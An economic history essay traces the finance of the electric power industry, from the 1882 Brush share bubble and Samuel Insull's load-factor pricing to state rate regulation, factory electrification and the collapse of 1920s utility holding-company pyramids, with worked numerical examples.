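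As in the Railway Mania, most shares were partly paid. A London correspondent reported in the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting* that £10 Brush shares on which investors had paid £4 were selling at £39. The buyer still owed £6, so this price was equivalent to £45 for a fully paid share. On May 16, 1882, the stock market valued the company's £238,000 of paid-up capital at £1,721,000, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted in Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future* (2011). Within days that value fell by £600,000. *The Economist* accepted that electric light might have a vast future, but it expected competition between rival systems to keep shareholders from getting rich, and it reminded readers of the railways.

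Brush's standard generator then turned out to power too few lamps to make light as cheaply as promised. The company had also bought rights to an incandescent lamp that proved worse than Edison's, and it discovered that another firm already held those rights.

Its directors made matters worse. In August 1882 they took the cash that the regional companies had paid for their rights and distributed it as a special dividend of 100%, with bonuses for themselves. In December they revealed bank loans that shareholders hadn't known about and called for more money to repay them. By the end of the year the shares had fallen 80% from their peak.

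Kennedy and Delargy calculated how much investors in the companies of 1882 had got back by 1914. Shareholders as a group recovered 43.5% of their money, including the value of the securities they still held. Someone who had put £100 into each of 38 companies, £3,800 in total, would have received £714 in cash and had £24 of securities left. Eighteen of the companies returned nothing. The inventors and promoters did better, because the companies had spent nearly as much on patents as shareholders got back.

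### Was the law to blame?

Many historians have blamed the Electric Lighting Act, which Parliament passed on August 18, 1882. Members wanted to avoid another set of local monopolies like the gas companies. The Act let a private company supply a district, but after 21 years the local authority could buy the business on what critics called "scrap metal" terms, paying the second-hand value of its plant and nothing for future profits.

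Kennedy and Delargy's 2011 paper tested this explanation against share prices. The first draft of the bill, in April, gave companies only seven years, yet Brush shares rose sharply after its publication. They fell as Parliament made the terms more generous. The Act also seems too mild to explain the crash. If a company earns a constant profit and investors discount it at 6%, the profits after the 21st year make up only 29% of its value. Losing all of them would not cut a share price by 80%. (The loss would be larger for a company whose profits were growing quickly.)

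The Act more plausibly explains why so little happened afterwards. By November 1884 no company was supplying electricity under it. New share issues by electrical companies fell from £2.2 million in 1882 to £91,000 in 1886. They recovered to £635,000 in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to relax the law, and to £745,000 in 1888, when it extended the 21 years to 42. Most of the money raised in those two years went to companies that supplied electricity, the ones the Act affected.

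Kennedy and Delargy reply in their later paper that a determined company could avoid the Act. In Liverpool, one strung its cables over rooftops to avoid needing permission to dig up the streets. They also show that municipal purchase was not disastrous for investors. Seventeen supply companies that local authorities bought before 1914 had earned an average of 11.1% a year. But at least twelve were founded after the law changed, and only one sale was compulsory, so these returns are weak evidence of what investors could expect under the 1882 terms. Eastbourne's company, founded in 1882, earned 12.4%, while its neighbour in Hastings earned 4.3%.

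Overpriced shares, poor equipment and Brush's directors most likely caused the crash, and the Act then probably slowed the recovery. The published version of the share-price study, *Shorting the Future* (2020), puts more weight on the directors than the 2011 draft did. *The False Start* accepts that the Act inhibited investment.

Cheap gas was another obstacle. London's largest gas company charged the equivalent of 79 cents per thousand cubic feet, about a third of New York's price. An hour of gaslight therefore cost 0.4 cents. Even if British companies could run an incandescent lamp for 40% less than Clarke's 1.3 cents, electric light would have cost about twice as much as gas. The higher cost didn't stop the boom, but it left the surviving companies selling mainly to hotels, theatres and rich households.

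### Who paid for American power stations

By 1891 the United States had almost 2,000 central stations, while Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count. American companies built them without a stock market boom like London's. Edison and his colleagues had to start their lamp factory with $10,000 of their own money because outside investors wouldn't pay for manufacturing. In most towns a local company bought the equipment, but these companies rarely had enough cash.

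The manufacturers therefore accepted the local companies' shares or bonds as part of the price. This won them orders but made their own fortunes depend on their customers' success. Edison took securities and shared the risk where his customer would have to compete with gas, but demanded full payment in cash where a town had no gas works.

His rival Thomson-Houston, run by a former shoe merchant named Charles Coffin, went further. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes how Coffin preferred to take bonds as payment and turn them into cash. A subsidiary guaranteed the bonds and sold them to private investors at a discount. For example, if a town's lighting company paid for a generator with $50,000 of bonds, Thomson-Houston might sell them for $40,000. It would have the cash at once, but if the lighting company stopped paying, Thomson-Houston would owe the bondholders the full interest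 and principal.

Edison General Electric brought Edison's manufacturing companies together in 1889. In April 1892 the bankers behind it and Thomson-Houston merged the two manufacturers to form General Electric. Each was worth about $15 million, and new shares and bonds raised the total to $47 million. Coffin became president, and his colleagues took most of the other top jobs.

The company's lawyers said the merger was necessary because each side held patents that blocked the other. Wise doubts this, since the two could have shared their patents by agreement, as General Electric and its remaining rival, Westinghouse, did in 1895. He thinks the bankers, led by J. P. Morgan, mainly wanted to stop a price war. Prices of generators and tram motors were falling fast, and Edison General Electric had already told its shareholders that competition was reducing profits. If he is right, investors had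 concluded that making electrical equipment would not be very profitable unless fewer companies did it.

A depression began early in 1893. Local companies stopped paying interest on their bonds, and General Electric had to honour Thomson-Houston's guarantees just as its own sales collapsed. It owed about $10 million and had $1.3 million in cash, and the bonds it still owned were almost impossible to sell. Its shares, which had reached $120 after the merger, fell to $31.25 by August.

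Morgan organised a group of investors to buy those bonds for cash. When business recovered, the bonds were worth three times what the group had paid. General Electric survived, though it laid off about 2,000 workers, two thirds of the total, at its factory in Schenectady, New York. The local companies' assets had kept much of their long-term value, but the profit went to investors who had the money to wait for the recovery.

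### What gas companies did next

The gas companies lost the lighting market slowly, and they found other things to sell. At first electric street lamps increased their sales, because people who got used to brighter streets burned more gas indoors. In the 1890s the gas mantle, a fabric mesh that glows when a flame heats it, gave much better light from less gas. Gas companies also promoted stoves and heaters. Edison had predicted in his notebook that electric competition would push gas into heating and enlarge its market, and *The Spectator* had suggested in 1880 that demand for cheaper gas as a fuel might protect much of the companies' profit.

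In Britain, coin-operated meters also let gas companies sell to poorer households without giving them credit. Kennedy and Delargy report that the number of British gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914 while gas sales doubled, so the average customer used a third less. Investors who sold gas shares in the panics of 1878 and 1879 had correctly foreseen a better light, but they hadn't allowed for the other uses of gas.

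Electricity's largest new uses also lay outside the lighting market. Power companies had a strong reason to look for them, because most customers want light during the same few hours. A station that sells only light leaves its generators idle for much of the day, but its investors still need a return on them. If they need $50,000 a year and the station sells five million lamp-hours, each lamp-hour must contribute one cent. If trams and workshops buy the same amount of power at other times of day, the contribution falls to half a cent. The station can then cut its prices and attract more customers. American engineers called this "building load". Pearl Street's owners had started on a small scale by selling electric fans to use spare power in summer, according to the archive's notes on *Report from Edison Electric Illuminating Co (New York)* (Sherburne Blake Eaton, 1884).

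Trams mattered much more. In 1888 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, opened the first fully successful electric tram system, in Richmond, Virginia, and other cities soon copied it. According to Kennedy and Delargy, industry and transport accounted for most of the electrical industry's growth from the mid-1880s, though lighting kept expanding. Factory motors and falling power prices later brought much more growth.

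The size of the gas lighting market was therefore a poor guide to the size of electricity's market. The first electric companies won only a small part of the gas market before their money ran out, but the industry that followed outgrew it. Even people inside the industry found it hard to foresee what would come next. General Electric's first annual report, in January 1893, was optimistic about local lighting and electric railways but did not mention alternating current, which would let power companies send electricity cheaply over long distances.

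## Cheaper power for factories and homes, 1907–1929

In 1907 only 8% of American homes had electricity, and steam engines drove most factory machinery. By 1932 two thirds of homes had it, though only 11% of farms did, and electric motors had replaced steam in most factories. Power companies made this possible by building larger generators and running them for more hours of the day, which cut their costs.

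Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, led the industry in both. He took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, and by the end of 1898 he had bought nearly every other company selling power in the city (Platt 1991, *The Electric City*). He still had to compete with gas, which gave cheaper light, and with the generators that hotels, department stores and factories could run themselves, often beside boilers they needed anyway for heating. Insull could win these large customers only by selling power for less than it cost them to make it.

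### Larger generators

Early power stations used steam engines with pistons, and bigger engines wasted less fuel. The station Insull built on Harrison Street burned 3–5 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour, while its predecessor burned 10–14. (A kilowatt-hour is the energy that ten 100-watt bulbs use in an hour.) By 1902 these engines had reached their practical limit. The largest one in Chicago drove a 3,500-kilowatt generator and shook so hard that it needed very expensive foundations.

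In a steam turbine, the steam spins a set of blades directly. General Electric's president, Charles Coffin, offered Insull a 1,000-kilowatt turbine, the largest available, but Insull insisted on at least 5,000 kilowatts. Coffin accepted the risk of building it, and Insull took responsibility for making it work commercially. The turbine started up at the new Fisk Street station in October 1903. Platt reports that the new generators weighed a tenth as much as the old engines. By 1907 engineers had developed a 12,000-kilowatt version that was no bigger or more expensive than the first model and used about a third less coal for each unit of electricity.

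Other companies followed, and turbines' share of American utilities' generating capacity rose from 20% in 1907 to 68% in 1927, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Most factories couldn't match the utilities, because a power plant that served one building was too small to use a large turbine.

### Load factor

A larger generator saves little if it stands idle. Load factor measures how fully a company uses its plant. It is the average demand over a period divided by the highest demand. If customers use 300 kilowatts on average over a year but 1,000 at the busiest moment, the load factor is 30%.

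Electricity was too expensive to store in large amounts, so a company had to own enough plant to meet its highest demand. Insull described this problem to engineering students in an 1898 lecture, printed in Scientific American Supplement as *The Development Of The Central Station Part 2*. Chicago's highest demand the previous winter had come at about 4:30 p.m. on December 20 and lasted less than half an hour. The whole plant was in use for only about 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, but the company paid interest on it all year, and interest was its largest cost.

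The cost of serving customers therefore varied greatly. A typical office building had a load factor of 3.7%, because it used electric light for only a few hours on dark afternoons. In Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, Insull gave load factors of 7% for a small clothing shop, 35% for customers who ran motors and 48% for an all-night restaurant. He calculated that a company selling at cost would have to charge the costliest of these customers over four times as much per unit as the cheapest.

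An invented example shows why he wanted factories. Suppose a station can supply 1,000 kilowatts. Interest and other fixed costs are $50 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, and coal and other running costs are 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At first it sells only evening lighting, the equivalent of 1,000 hours a year at full power. It then signs up factories that take 800 kilowatts for 2,500 hours a year. The result depends on whether the factories stop work before the evening peak:

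| | Lighting only | With factories that stop before the evening | With factories that add 400 kW to the evening peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW | 1,400 kW |
| Yearly sales | 1 million kWh | 3 million kWh | 3 million kWh |
| Load factor | 11% | 34% | 24% |
| Fixed cost per kWh | 5.0 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Running cost per kWh | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
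| Total cost per kWh | 6.0 cents | 2.7 cents | 3.3 cents |

The company doesn't have to charge everyone the average. Suppose the factories can generate their own power for 2.5 cents, so the company offers it to them for 2 cents. If they stop using power before the evening peak, they cost only 1 cent to serve and contribute $20,000 a year towards the fixed costs. Lighting customers then have to cover $30,000 of those costs instead of $50,000, so their price can fall from 6 cents to 4, though that is still twice what the factories pay.

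Insull based his prices on this reasoning. In 1897 he began testing a meter, invented by Arthur Wright of Brighton, England, that recorded each customer's highest demand as well as total use. Customers paid a high price for some of their units and a much lower price for the rest. Their highest demand determined how many units were charged at the high price. When the company introduced this system in 1898, the average household's price fell from 19.5 cents to 13.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

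But evening lighting grew so fast that the load factor worsened. Insull found the daytime demand he needed in the city's trams and elevated railways. In 1902 they used over three times as much electricity as all his customers combined, and generated nearly all of it themselves. The Lake Street Elevated, the first to sign, paid a fixed yearly sum for each kilowatt of its highest demand and less than 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour, about a third of what other large power users paid. In return it promised to pay for at least the amount of electricity it would use at a load factor of 35%.

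By 1907 railways took 56% of the company's output. The company's load factor rose from 30% to 40% between 1898 and 1908, so it sold a third more electricity for each kilowatt of peak demand. The guaranteed payments also helped Insull borrow for new power stations. The number of buildings' own generating plants installed each year fell from 107 in 1903 to 17 in 1910.

Power companies across the country made a similar improvement. *Historical Statistics of the United States*, the standard government compilation, gives the utilities' output as 5.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 1907 and 92 billion in 1929. Given the capacity figures in Devine, the average generator ran at 25% of its capacity in 1907 and 35% in 1929. (These percentages are not quite load factors, because they also count spare plant. Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's best-known engineer, objected to mixing up the two measures in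 a lecture reproduced by Steinmetz Decoded.)

Insull also worked hard to sell to households. His company wired six lighting outlets free of charge and let customers pay for the rest in monthly instalments. In 1908 it offered ten thousand electric irons on free trial. In 1923, when electric refrigerators reached the market, it added more than 75,000 customers, its most in any year up to then, according to *Commonwealth Edison Company*. An iron used power during the day and a refrigerator used it around the clock, so both raised the load factor.

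### How regulators set the price

At first, cities regulated power companies through franchises, the permits a company needed to run wires along the streets. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York gave this role to strong state commissions. Wisconsin's commission could set prices, decide whether new companies could enter the business, and control new construction and the sale of shares and bonds, according to the Cato Review of Business & Government. Most other states followed by the early 1920s.

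Commissions set prices with a formula that is still in use:

Permitted revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

Operating cost covers fuel, wages, repairs and taxes. Depreciation repays investors for plant as it wears out. The rate base is the capital still invested, and the allowed return is the percentage that investors may earn on it.

Suppose a company has a rate base of $100 million, an allowed return of 7%, operating costs of $13 million and depreciation of $4 million. It may collect $24 million a year. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 2.4 cents.

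The company then spends $20 million on turbines that cut its operating costs by $6 million a year:

| Millions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Depreciation | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Return at 7% | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Permitted revenue | 24.0 | 20.2 |
| Price per kWh | 2.4 cents | 2.0 cents |

Users get the $3.8 million a year that remains of the saving after paying for the turbines. Investors receive more dollars only because they put in more capital, and their return is still 7%.

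This happens only when the commission resets the price, which can take years of hearings and appeals. Until then the company keeps charging 2.4 cents, and investors earn 10.2%. The delay gives managers a reason to cut costs, because the company would gain nothing if it had to pass on every saving immediately.

Inflation could also delay a price cut. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the US Supreme Court ruled that regulated companies were entitled to a return on the "fair value" of their property, which could depend on the cost of rebuilding it. Construction costs rose steeply during the First World War. If a commission raised the rate base in the example by half, from $120 million to $180 million, permitted revenue would be $24.4 million and users would lose the whole saving.

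### Did regulation lower prices?

Falling prices don't prove that the formula worked, because an unregulated monopoly also gains from cutting its price when its costs fall. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopoly passes on half of any fall in the cost of supplying another unit.

Insull cut household prices by about a third in 1898 and then by nearly another quarter over the following decade, before Illinois had a state commission. He did so to take customers from gas companies and use more of his power stations' capacity. He also wanted regulation, and in 1898 he told the industry's trade association that each company should have an exclusive franchise in return for prices set at cost plus a reasonable profit.

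Stigler and Friedland were the first economists to measure the effect of regulation, in *What Can Regulators Regulate* (1962). About a third of the states still had no commission around 1920, so they compared prices in states with and without one. They allowed for differences in income, fuel prices, the share of people living in cities and the share of power from cheap hydroelectric plants. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Stigler and Friedland concluded that customers and capital could move too easily for any company to charge much above cost, which left regulators with little to do.

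The estimate contained a mistake, which Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993). The calculation marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the measured effect ten times too small. It also used base-10 logarithms, so the effect looked smaller still to anyone who read them as natural logarithms. A price cut of 25%, for example, is a change of −0.125 in a base-10 logarithm. Divided by ten, that becomes −0.0125, which looks like a cut of about 1%.

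When Peltzman corrected both errors, regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. But the effect on price was still not statistically significant, because prices varied so much between states for other reasons. The study therefore can't show whether regulation lowered prices.

Other economists have questioned the comparison, and Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* summarises their work. In 1978 Gregg Jarrell pointed out that companies in states without a commission were still subject to city franchises, so the study compared two kinds of regulation. He also found that the first states to set up commissions already had lower prices, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. He took this as evidence that the companies had captured their regulators, meaning that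 the commissions served the companies rather than customers.

Another explanation is that companies needed higher prices to pay for growth. They had invested in plant they couldn't move, and a corrupt or hostile city council could refuse them a fair price once they had built it. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states tended to adopt regulation early when they were short of generating capacity and few homes had electricity. If state commissions protected investors from city politics, companies should have built more under them.

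In 2012 Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson tested that prediction on data from 1902 to 1937 and found the opposite. Companies under state regulation added capacity more slowly, which fits Jarrell's view better. Upadhyaya and Mixon also concluded in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (1995) that commissions responded mainly to the companies and tended to act when falling prices threatened profits.

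Competition probably protected large customers better than commissions did. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their electric motors, so utilities had to offer low prices to win their business. By 1919 factories were buying the power for 57% of their motors, but a large plant could still go back to generating its own.

For lower prices, households depended more than factories did on competition from gas, on regulators and on the possibility that their city would take over the electricity company. In 1905 Chicago's voters elected a mayor, Edward Dunne, who promised public ownership of the trams. Samuel Insull kept his electricity company private, but the city council used Insull's own calculations to set maximum prices for his lighting customers. City-owned plants produced only about 5% of the country's electricity by 1932, so the threat of a takeover may have mattered more than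 the power they sold.

Prices for large customers would probably have fallen without state commissions, because costs were falling and those customers had alternatives. This is less certain for households, because the studies mostly compare average prices.

### How factories used electric motors

A steam-powered factory had one large engine. It turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, and friction used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Managers had to arrange machines in rows beneath the shafts, with those that needed the most power close to the engine. If the engine or the main shaft broke, a room or even the whole factory stopped.

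Electric motors changed this in three stages, as Devine describes. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, so they could shut down one group without stopping the others. Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Engineers called this "unit drive", and it became the usual method only after the First World War.

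Giving each machine its own motor saved energy, but the saving was not very important. At the US Government Printing Office, 13 presses with their own motors used 12% less electricity per impression than the same presses driven as a group. Power usually made up only 0.5% to 3% of a manufacturer's costs, so even halving the power bill would usually cut total costs by at most 1.5%.

Factories gained much more from the changes they could make once the shafts were gone. They could put machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could carry heavy parts through space that belts had blocked, and better light and more accurate machine speeds improved the work. The Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building, and its pressroom's output rose by 15%. A cotton manufacturer in Rhode Island reported that its output rose by more than 25%. The superintendent of the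 Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have installed electric motors even if they had used several times as much power.

These examples come from engineers and managers who favoured electric motors, so they probably show better results than most factories got. The figures for all manufacturing are less open to that objection, but it is harder to tell how much of the change was due to electricity:

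| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, as a share of power for driving machinery | 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 128 | 220 |
| Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) | 100 | 85 | 70 | 107 |

Factory output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s, after rising by 12% in the decade before. Capital productivity also rose, after falling steadily since at least 1879. In 1929 factories produced 64% more than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) identifies the shift to electric power, and the reorganisation of factories that went with it, as the turning point. But large companies were also improving their management in those years, and those changes are difficult to separate from electrification because reorganising a factory was partly a job for managers.

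Paul David, the economist who had criticised Fogel's work on railways, argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the gains from electricity took forty years from the opening of Pearl Street because manufacturers had little reason to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked. To get the full benefit, they needed new factories, new machine tools and engineers who knew how to lay out a plant without shafts. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Joachim Nagel (2026), the president of Germany's central bank, draws on David's paper in a speech about AI. He expects a shorter delay this time, because people have adopted AI much faster and it runs on computer networks that already exist.

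Utilities helped shorten the delay. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and gave free engineering advice on how to use them. Small firms benefited most, since many couldn't afford their own power plant and had been renting power from a landlord's shaft.

More recent studies use differences between places and industries to separate the effect of electricity from other changes. In *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada found that electrification raised output per worker in American manufacturing, while its effect on employment varied between industries. In *Taking Technology to Task* (2013), Rowena Gray found that electrification increased demand for clerical, planning and other office skills relative to manual ones. Within manual work, it reduced demand for jobs that needed dexterity, which had been in the middle of the skill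 range.

### How much users gained

The utilities' revenue and output give a rough range for how much customers gained from cheaper power. Like the social saving for railways, the calculation needs a baseline, which here is the 1907 price.

People gain less on the extra units that they buy only because the price has fallen. If demand stays the same in other respects, the total gain therefore lies between two limits:

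- **Lower bound** = fall in price × quantity sold in 1907
- **Upper bound** = fall in price × quantity sold in 1929

According to the 1907 census of the industry, power companies took in about $170 million that year, or 2.9 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated. In 1929 they took in about $1.94 billion, or 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Consumer prices rose by about 83% between those years. If electricity prices had risen as much, a kilowatt-hour would have cost 5.3 cents in 1929.

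| | Price in 1907 | Price in 1929 | Fall | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the money of each year | 2.9 cents | 2.1 cents | 0.8 cents | $47 million | $740 million |
| In 1929 dollars | 5.3 cents | 2.1 cents | 3.2 cents | $190 million | $2.9 billion |

The second row is the better guide because wages and other prices had also risen. The range is very wide because sales grew almost sixteenfold, but the true figure is probably much closer to the top. The lower bound assumes that, at the old price, Americans in 1929 would have bought no more electricity than they did in 1907, although the country was richer and had millions of new homes, appliances and motors. If they would have bought half as much as they actually did, and demand fell evenly as the price rose, the gain was about $2.2 billion a year.

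The owners' profits have to be estimated too. Census reports put the cost of the industry's plant at $9.3 billion in 1927 and $12.7 billion in 1932, which suggests about $10.6 billion in 1929. Commissions commonly allowed returns of 6–8%. At 7%, shareholders and lenders together would have earned about $740 million.

Owners would then have captured about 25% of the combined gains to owners and users, or $740 million out of $2.9 billion, including the normal return on capital. If investors needed 6% to supply the capital, only about $106 million was above-normal profit, and the owners' share without the normal return falls to about 5%. At the upper bound for users' gains, the two shares would be 20% and 3.5%.

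These shares probably overstate how much of electricity's total value the owners kept, because they leave out what customers already gained at the 1907 price. Someone willing to pay 20 cents for a unit of electric light in 1907 gained 10 cents by buying it for 10, but the calculation counts only the later savings. It also leaves out the profits of General Electric and other manufacturers, and the fees that holding companies charged the utilities they controlled, which lowers the shares. The estimate also depends on the assumed 7% return. If the utilities earned 8% and investors still needed only 6%, above-normal profit would have been twice as large.

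## Utility shares from the 1920s boom to today

State commissions limited what a power company could earn on its plant, yet in 1929 investors paid more than three times book value for shares in the big city power companies. Book value is the money shareholders put in plus the profits the company kept, as recorded in its accounts. Many investors no longer bought power companies' shares directly, but instead bought shares in holding companies, whose main assets were controlling stakes in power companies or in other holding companies. By 1930, 19 holding companies controlled 90% of the operating companies, which ran the power stations and wires, according to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993).

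Holding companies had begun as a way to help small-town utilities, which usually paid high interest and couldn't afford their own engineers. In 1912 Samuel Insull formed Middle West Utilities to buy such companies and supply them with money and expertise. It started with lines serving 140 small towns in southern Indiana and reached 400 communities in 13 states within five years. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) quotes Insull's biographer Forrest McDonald, who thought that Middle West "would always be better at building utilities than at making money".

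### How a pyramid magnified profits and losses

A holding company could control a power company by buying only its voting shares, and it could borrow most of the money to do so. Another holding company could then buy control of the first in the same way, creating what contemporaries called a pyramid.

Suppose a power company's plant cost $100 million. The company raised $50 million from bonds paying 5%, $25 million from preferred shares paying 6%, and $25 million from ordinary shares, the only ones with votes. A middle company buys all the ordinary shares for $25 million and raises that money in the same proportions. A top company buys the middle company's ordinary shares for $6.25 million, also raising three quarters of the money from bonds and preferred shares. The top company's ordinary shareholders then control a $100 million plant with about $1.6 million.

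| Millions of dollars a year | Plant earns 6% | Profit rises 5% | Profit falls 10% | Profit falls 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company's operating profit | 6.00 | 6.30 | 5.40 | 5.10 |
| Its interest and preferred dividends | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Left for the middle company | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Middle company's interest and preferred dividends | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
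| Left for the top company | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Top company's interest and preferred dividends | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left for the top company's ordinary shareholders | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.15 | nothing |
| Change for those shareholders | | +40% | −80% | −100% |

Bondholders and preferred shareholders receive fixed sums, so almost all of any change in profit reaches the few people at the top. In a normal year, they earn 48% on their money from a plant that earns 6%. If operating profit falls by 15%, the top company receives $100,000 but owes its bondholders about $156,000, so it defaults. The power company itself is still sound, with $1.1 million left over after paying its own bondholders and preferred shareholders in full.

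Real pyramids often had more layers. Kent cites a chain of five companies in which an average return of 5% at the power companies became 295% at the top. Huitt's *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act* describes a chain of twelve companies at Associated Gas and Electric. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, reported in 1995 that five large systems in 1931 were each controlled by the owners of ordinary shares worth less than 1% of the system's assets.

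Control could also cost less than in the example, because an owner didn't need all the votes when thousands of small investors held the rest. Insull controlled Chicago's Commonwealth Edison through two investment trusts that held about 17% of its shares. Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)* reported that the trusts also held 29% of Middle West.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 to the US Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who was then chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. The Senate refused to seat Smith, and in 1928 it told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the gas and electric industry. The inquiry lasted seven years and filled about 100 volumes.

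Investigators found that many companies had "written up" their assets, recording them at more than anyone had really paid. For example, a holding company might buy a power plant for $10 million and sell it to its own subsidiary for $15 million. The subsidiary would then record a $15 million asset and the parent a $5 million profit, though the plant itself was unchanged. If a state commission included the full $15 million in the rate base and allowed a 7% return, customers would pay an extra $350,000 a year.

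Companies also raised their recorded values by inflating construction costs, or by assuming large savings from mergers that had not yet produced any. The FTC examined 151 companies with assets of $8.5 billion, and their write-ups totaled $1.4 billion according to the SEC and at least $1.5 billion according to Kent. About a sixth of the recorded capital was fictitious, so accounts from the 1920s exaggerate how much investors had put into electricity.

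Holding companies also charged their power companies for engineering, accounting and management. Some made profits of 50% to more than 300% over the cost of these services. Others had a power company borrow on its good credit and then took the money as an unsecured loan. State commissions could do little about this because they had no authority over parent companies in other states and usually had small staffs.

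The inquiry shows what some holding companies did, but not whether power companies' other shareholders were worse off on balance. The legal scholar Paul Mahoney tested this with share prices from 1935, when Congress was debating whether to break up the holding-company pyramids. Shares of both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the law looked more likely to pass. He concluded that outside shareholders in the subsidiaries had benefited from having a parent in control. This is evidence against the view that every parent was draining its subsidiaries. But many of the weakest groups had already failed by 1935, and shares may also have fallen because investors feared low prices from forced sales in a depressed market.

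### Share prices in 1929

Utility shares rose faster than the rest of the market in 1929. From the start of the year to their peak, utilities gained 48%, industrial companies 20% and railways 19%, according to Harold Bierman of Cornell University. On September 1, utilities made up $14.8 billion, or 18%, of the value of shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

Investors were paying very high prices even for companies that ran their own power stations or gas works:

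| Highest price in 1929 | Multiple of book value | Multiple of yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Gas of New York | 3.34 | 39 |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago) | 3.31 | 35 |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 3.30 | 28 |
| Public Service of New Jersey | 3.14 | 35 |
| Detroit Edison | 3.06 | 35 |

A group of industrial companies sold for only about 15 times their earnings that year.

In October the Massachusetts utility commission reminded investors that it could take profits away. Boston's Edison company had asked to split each of its shares into several cheaper ones, which would not have changed their total value. The shares had a book value of $164 and had reached $440. The commission refused, said the shares were not worth their price, and advised the company to charge its customers less. The share price fell from $360 to $328 the next trading day. At the same time, New York was starting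 an inquiry into its own utility regulation.

Bierman thinks this news helped to cause the stock market crash two weeks later. Utility shares fell first and furthest, losing 55% between the end of September and the end of November. But industrial shares fell 48% over the same period, and no commission set the prices industrial companies charged, so bad news about regulation can explain only part of the crash. Shares in holding companies fell more than shares in operating companies. Consolidated Gas lost 56% from its highest price of the year to its lowest, while the holding company Electric Bond and Share lost 74%.

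### Who lost money

In 1927 a reporter asked Insull what would happen to holding companies if the industry's revenue began to fall. He replied that a disastrous slump was "practically inconceivable". He was nearly right about the power business. Cudahy and Henderson report that electric utilities' revenue fell by only 6% in the Depression, while manufacturers' revenue fell by 63%.

A 6% fall in revenue was still enough to ruin a pyramid of holding companies. Suppose the power company in the example has revenue of $20 million and costs of $14 million. If revenue falls by 6% and costs stay the same, profit falls by a fifth, from $6 million to $4.8 million. The middle company can then pay its bondholders but not all of its preferred dividends, and the top company receives nothing.

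Insull had made his pyramid more fragile to keep control of it. In 1928 he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had been buying large blocks of shares in his companies. Insull set up his two investment trusts above the existing holding companies to protect his position, and in 1930 he bought out Eaton for $56 million. He borrowed $20 million of this in New York, with the trusts' shares as security. When share prices fell, he had to pledge more, and by the end of 1931 he had pledged everything the trusts owned.

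The New York banks brought in the accountants Arthur Andersen, who changed how Middle West recorded depreciation. Insull had set money aside to replace plant eventually, while the new method charged an equal part of the plant's cost every year. Under that method, Middle West had never made a profit. McDonald thinks the banks were looking for an excuse to remove Insull, but the dispute also shows how much reported profits depended on an estimate of how long a turbine would last. Insull resigned in June 1932 and was later acquitted in three trials.

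Insull's three operating companies around Chicago survived. Time described their earnings as "nearly as good as ever", and in the summer of 1932 they managed to refinance $65 million of short-term debt. Commonwealth Edison had the highest credit rating but still had to offer 5½% bonds at 7% below face value.

At Middle West, how much investors recovered depended on the kind of security they held. The reorganised company issued 3.3 million new shares, according to Time's *After Insull*. Banks that had made secured loans received 52% of them and bondholders 39%. The 600,000 shareholders, who had originally paid $220 million, shared the remaining 9%. They received one new share for every four old preferred shares or 100 old ordinary shares.

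In 1932, the public owned $2.65 billion of securities in Insull's companies. The historian Arthur Taylor, whose work Cudahy and Henderson cite, calculated that investors had lost $638 million, or 24%, by the time the last reorganisation ended in 1946. Almost all of the loss was in the holding companies and investment trusts. The 24% is an average for investors who held their securities for all fourteen years, and many who had bought shares in the trusts lost everything.

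The national figures for 1929 to 1936, which include gas companies, follow the same pattern:

| | Holding companies | Operating companies |
|---|---|---|
| Went into bankruptcy or receivership | 53 | 36 |
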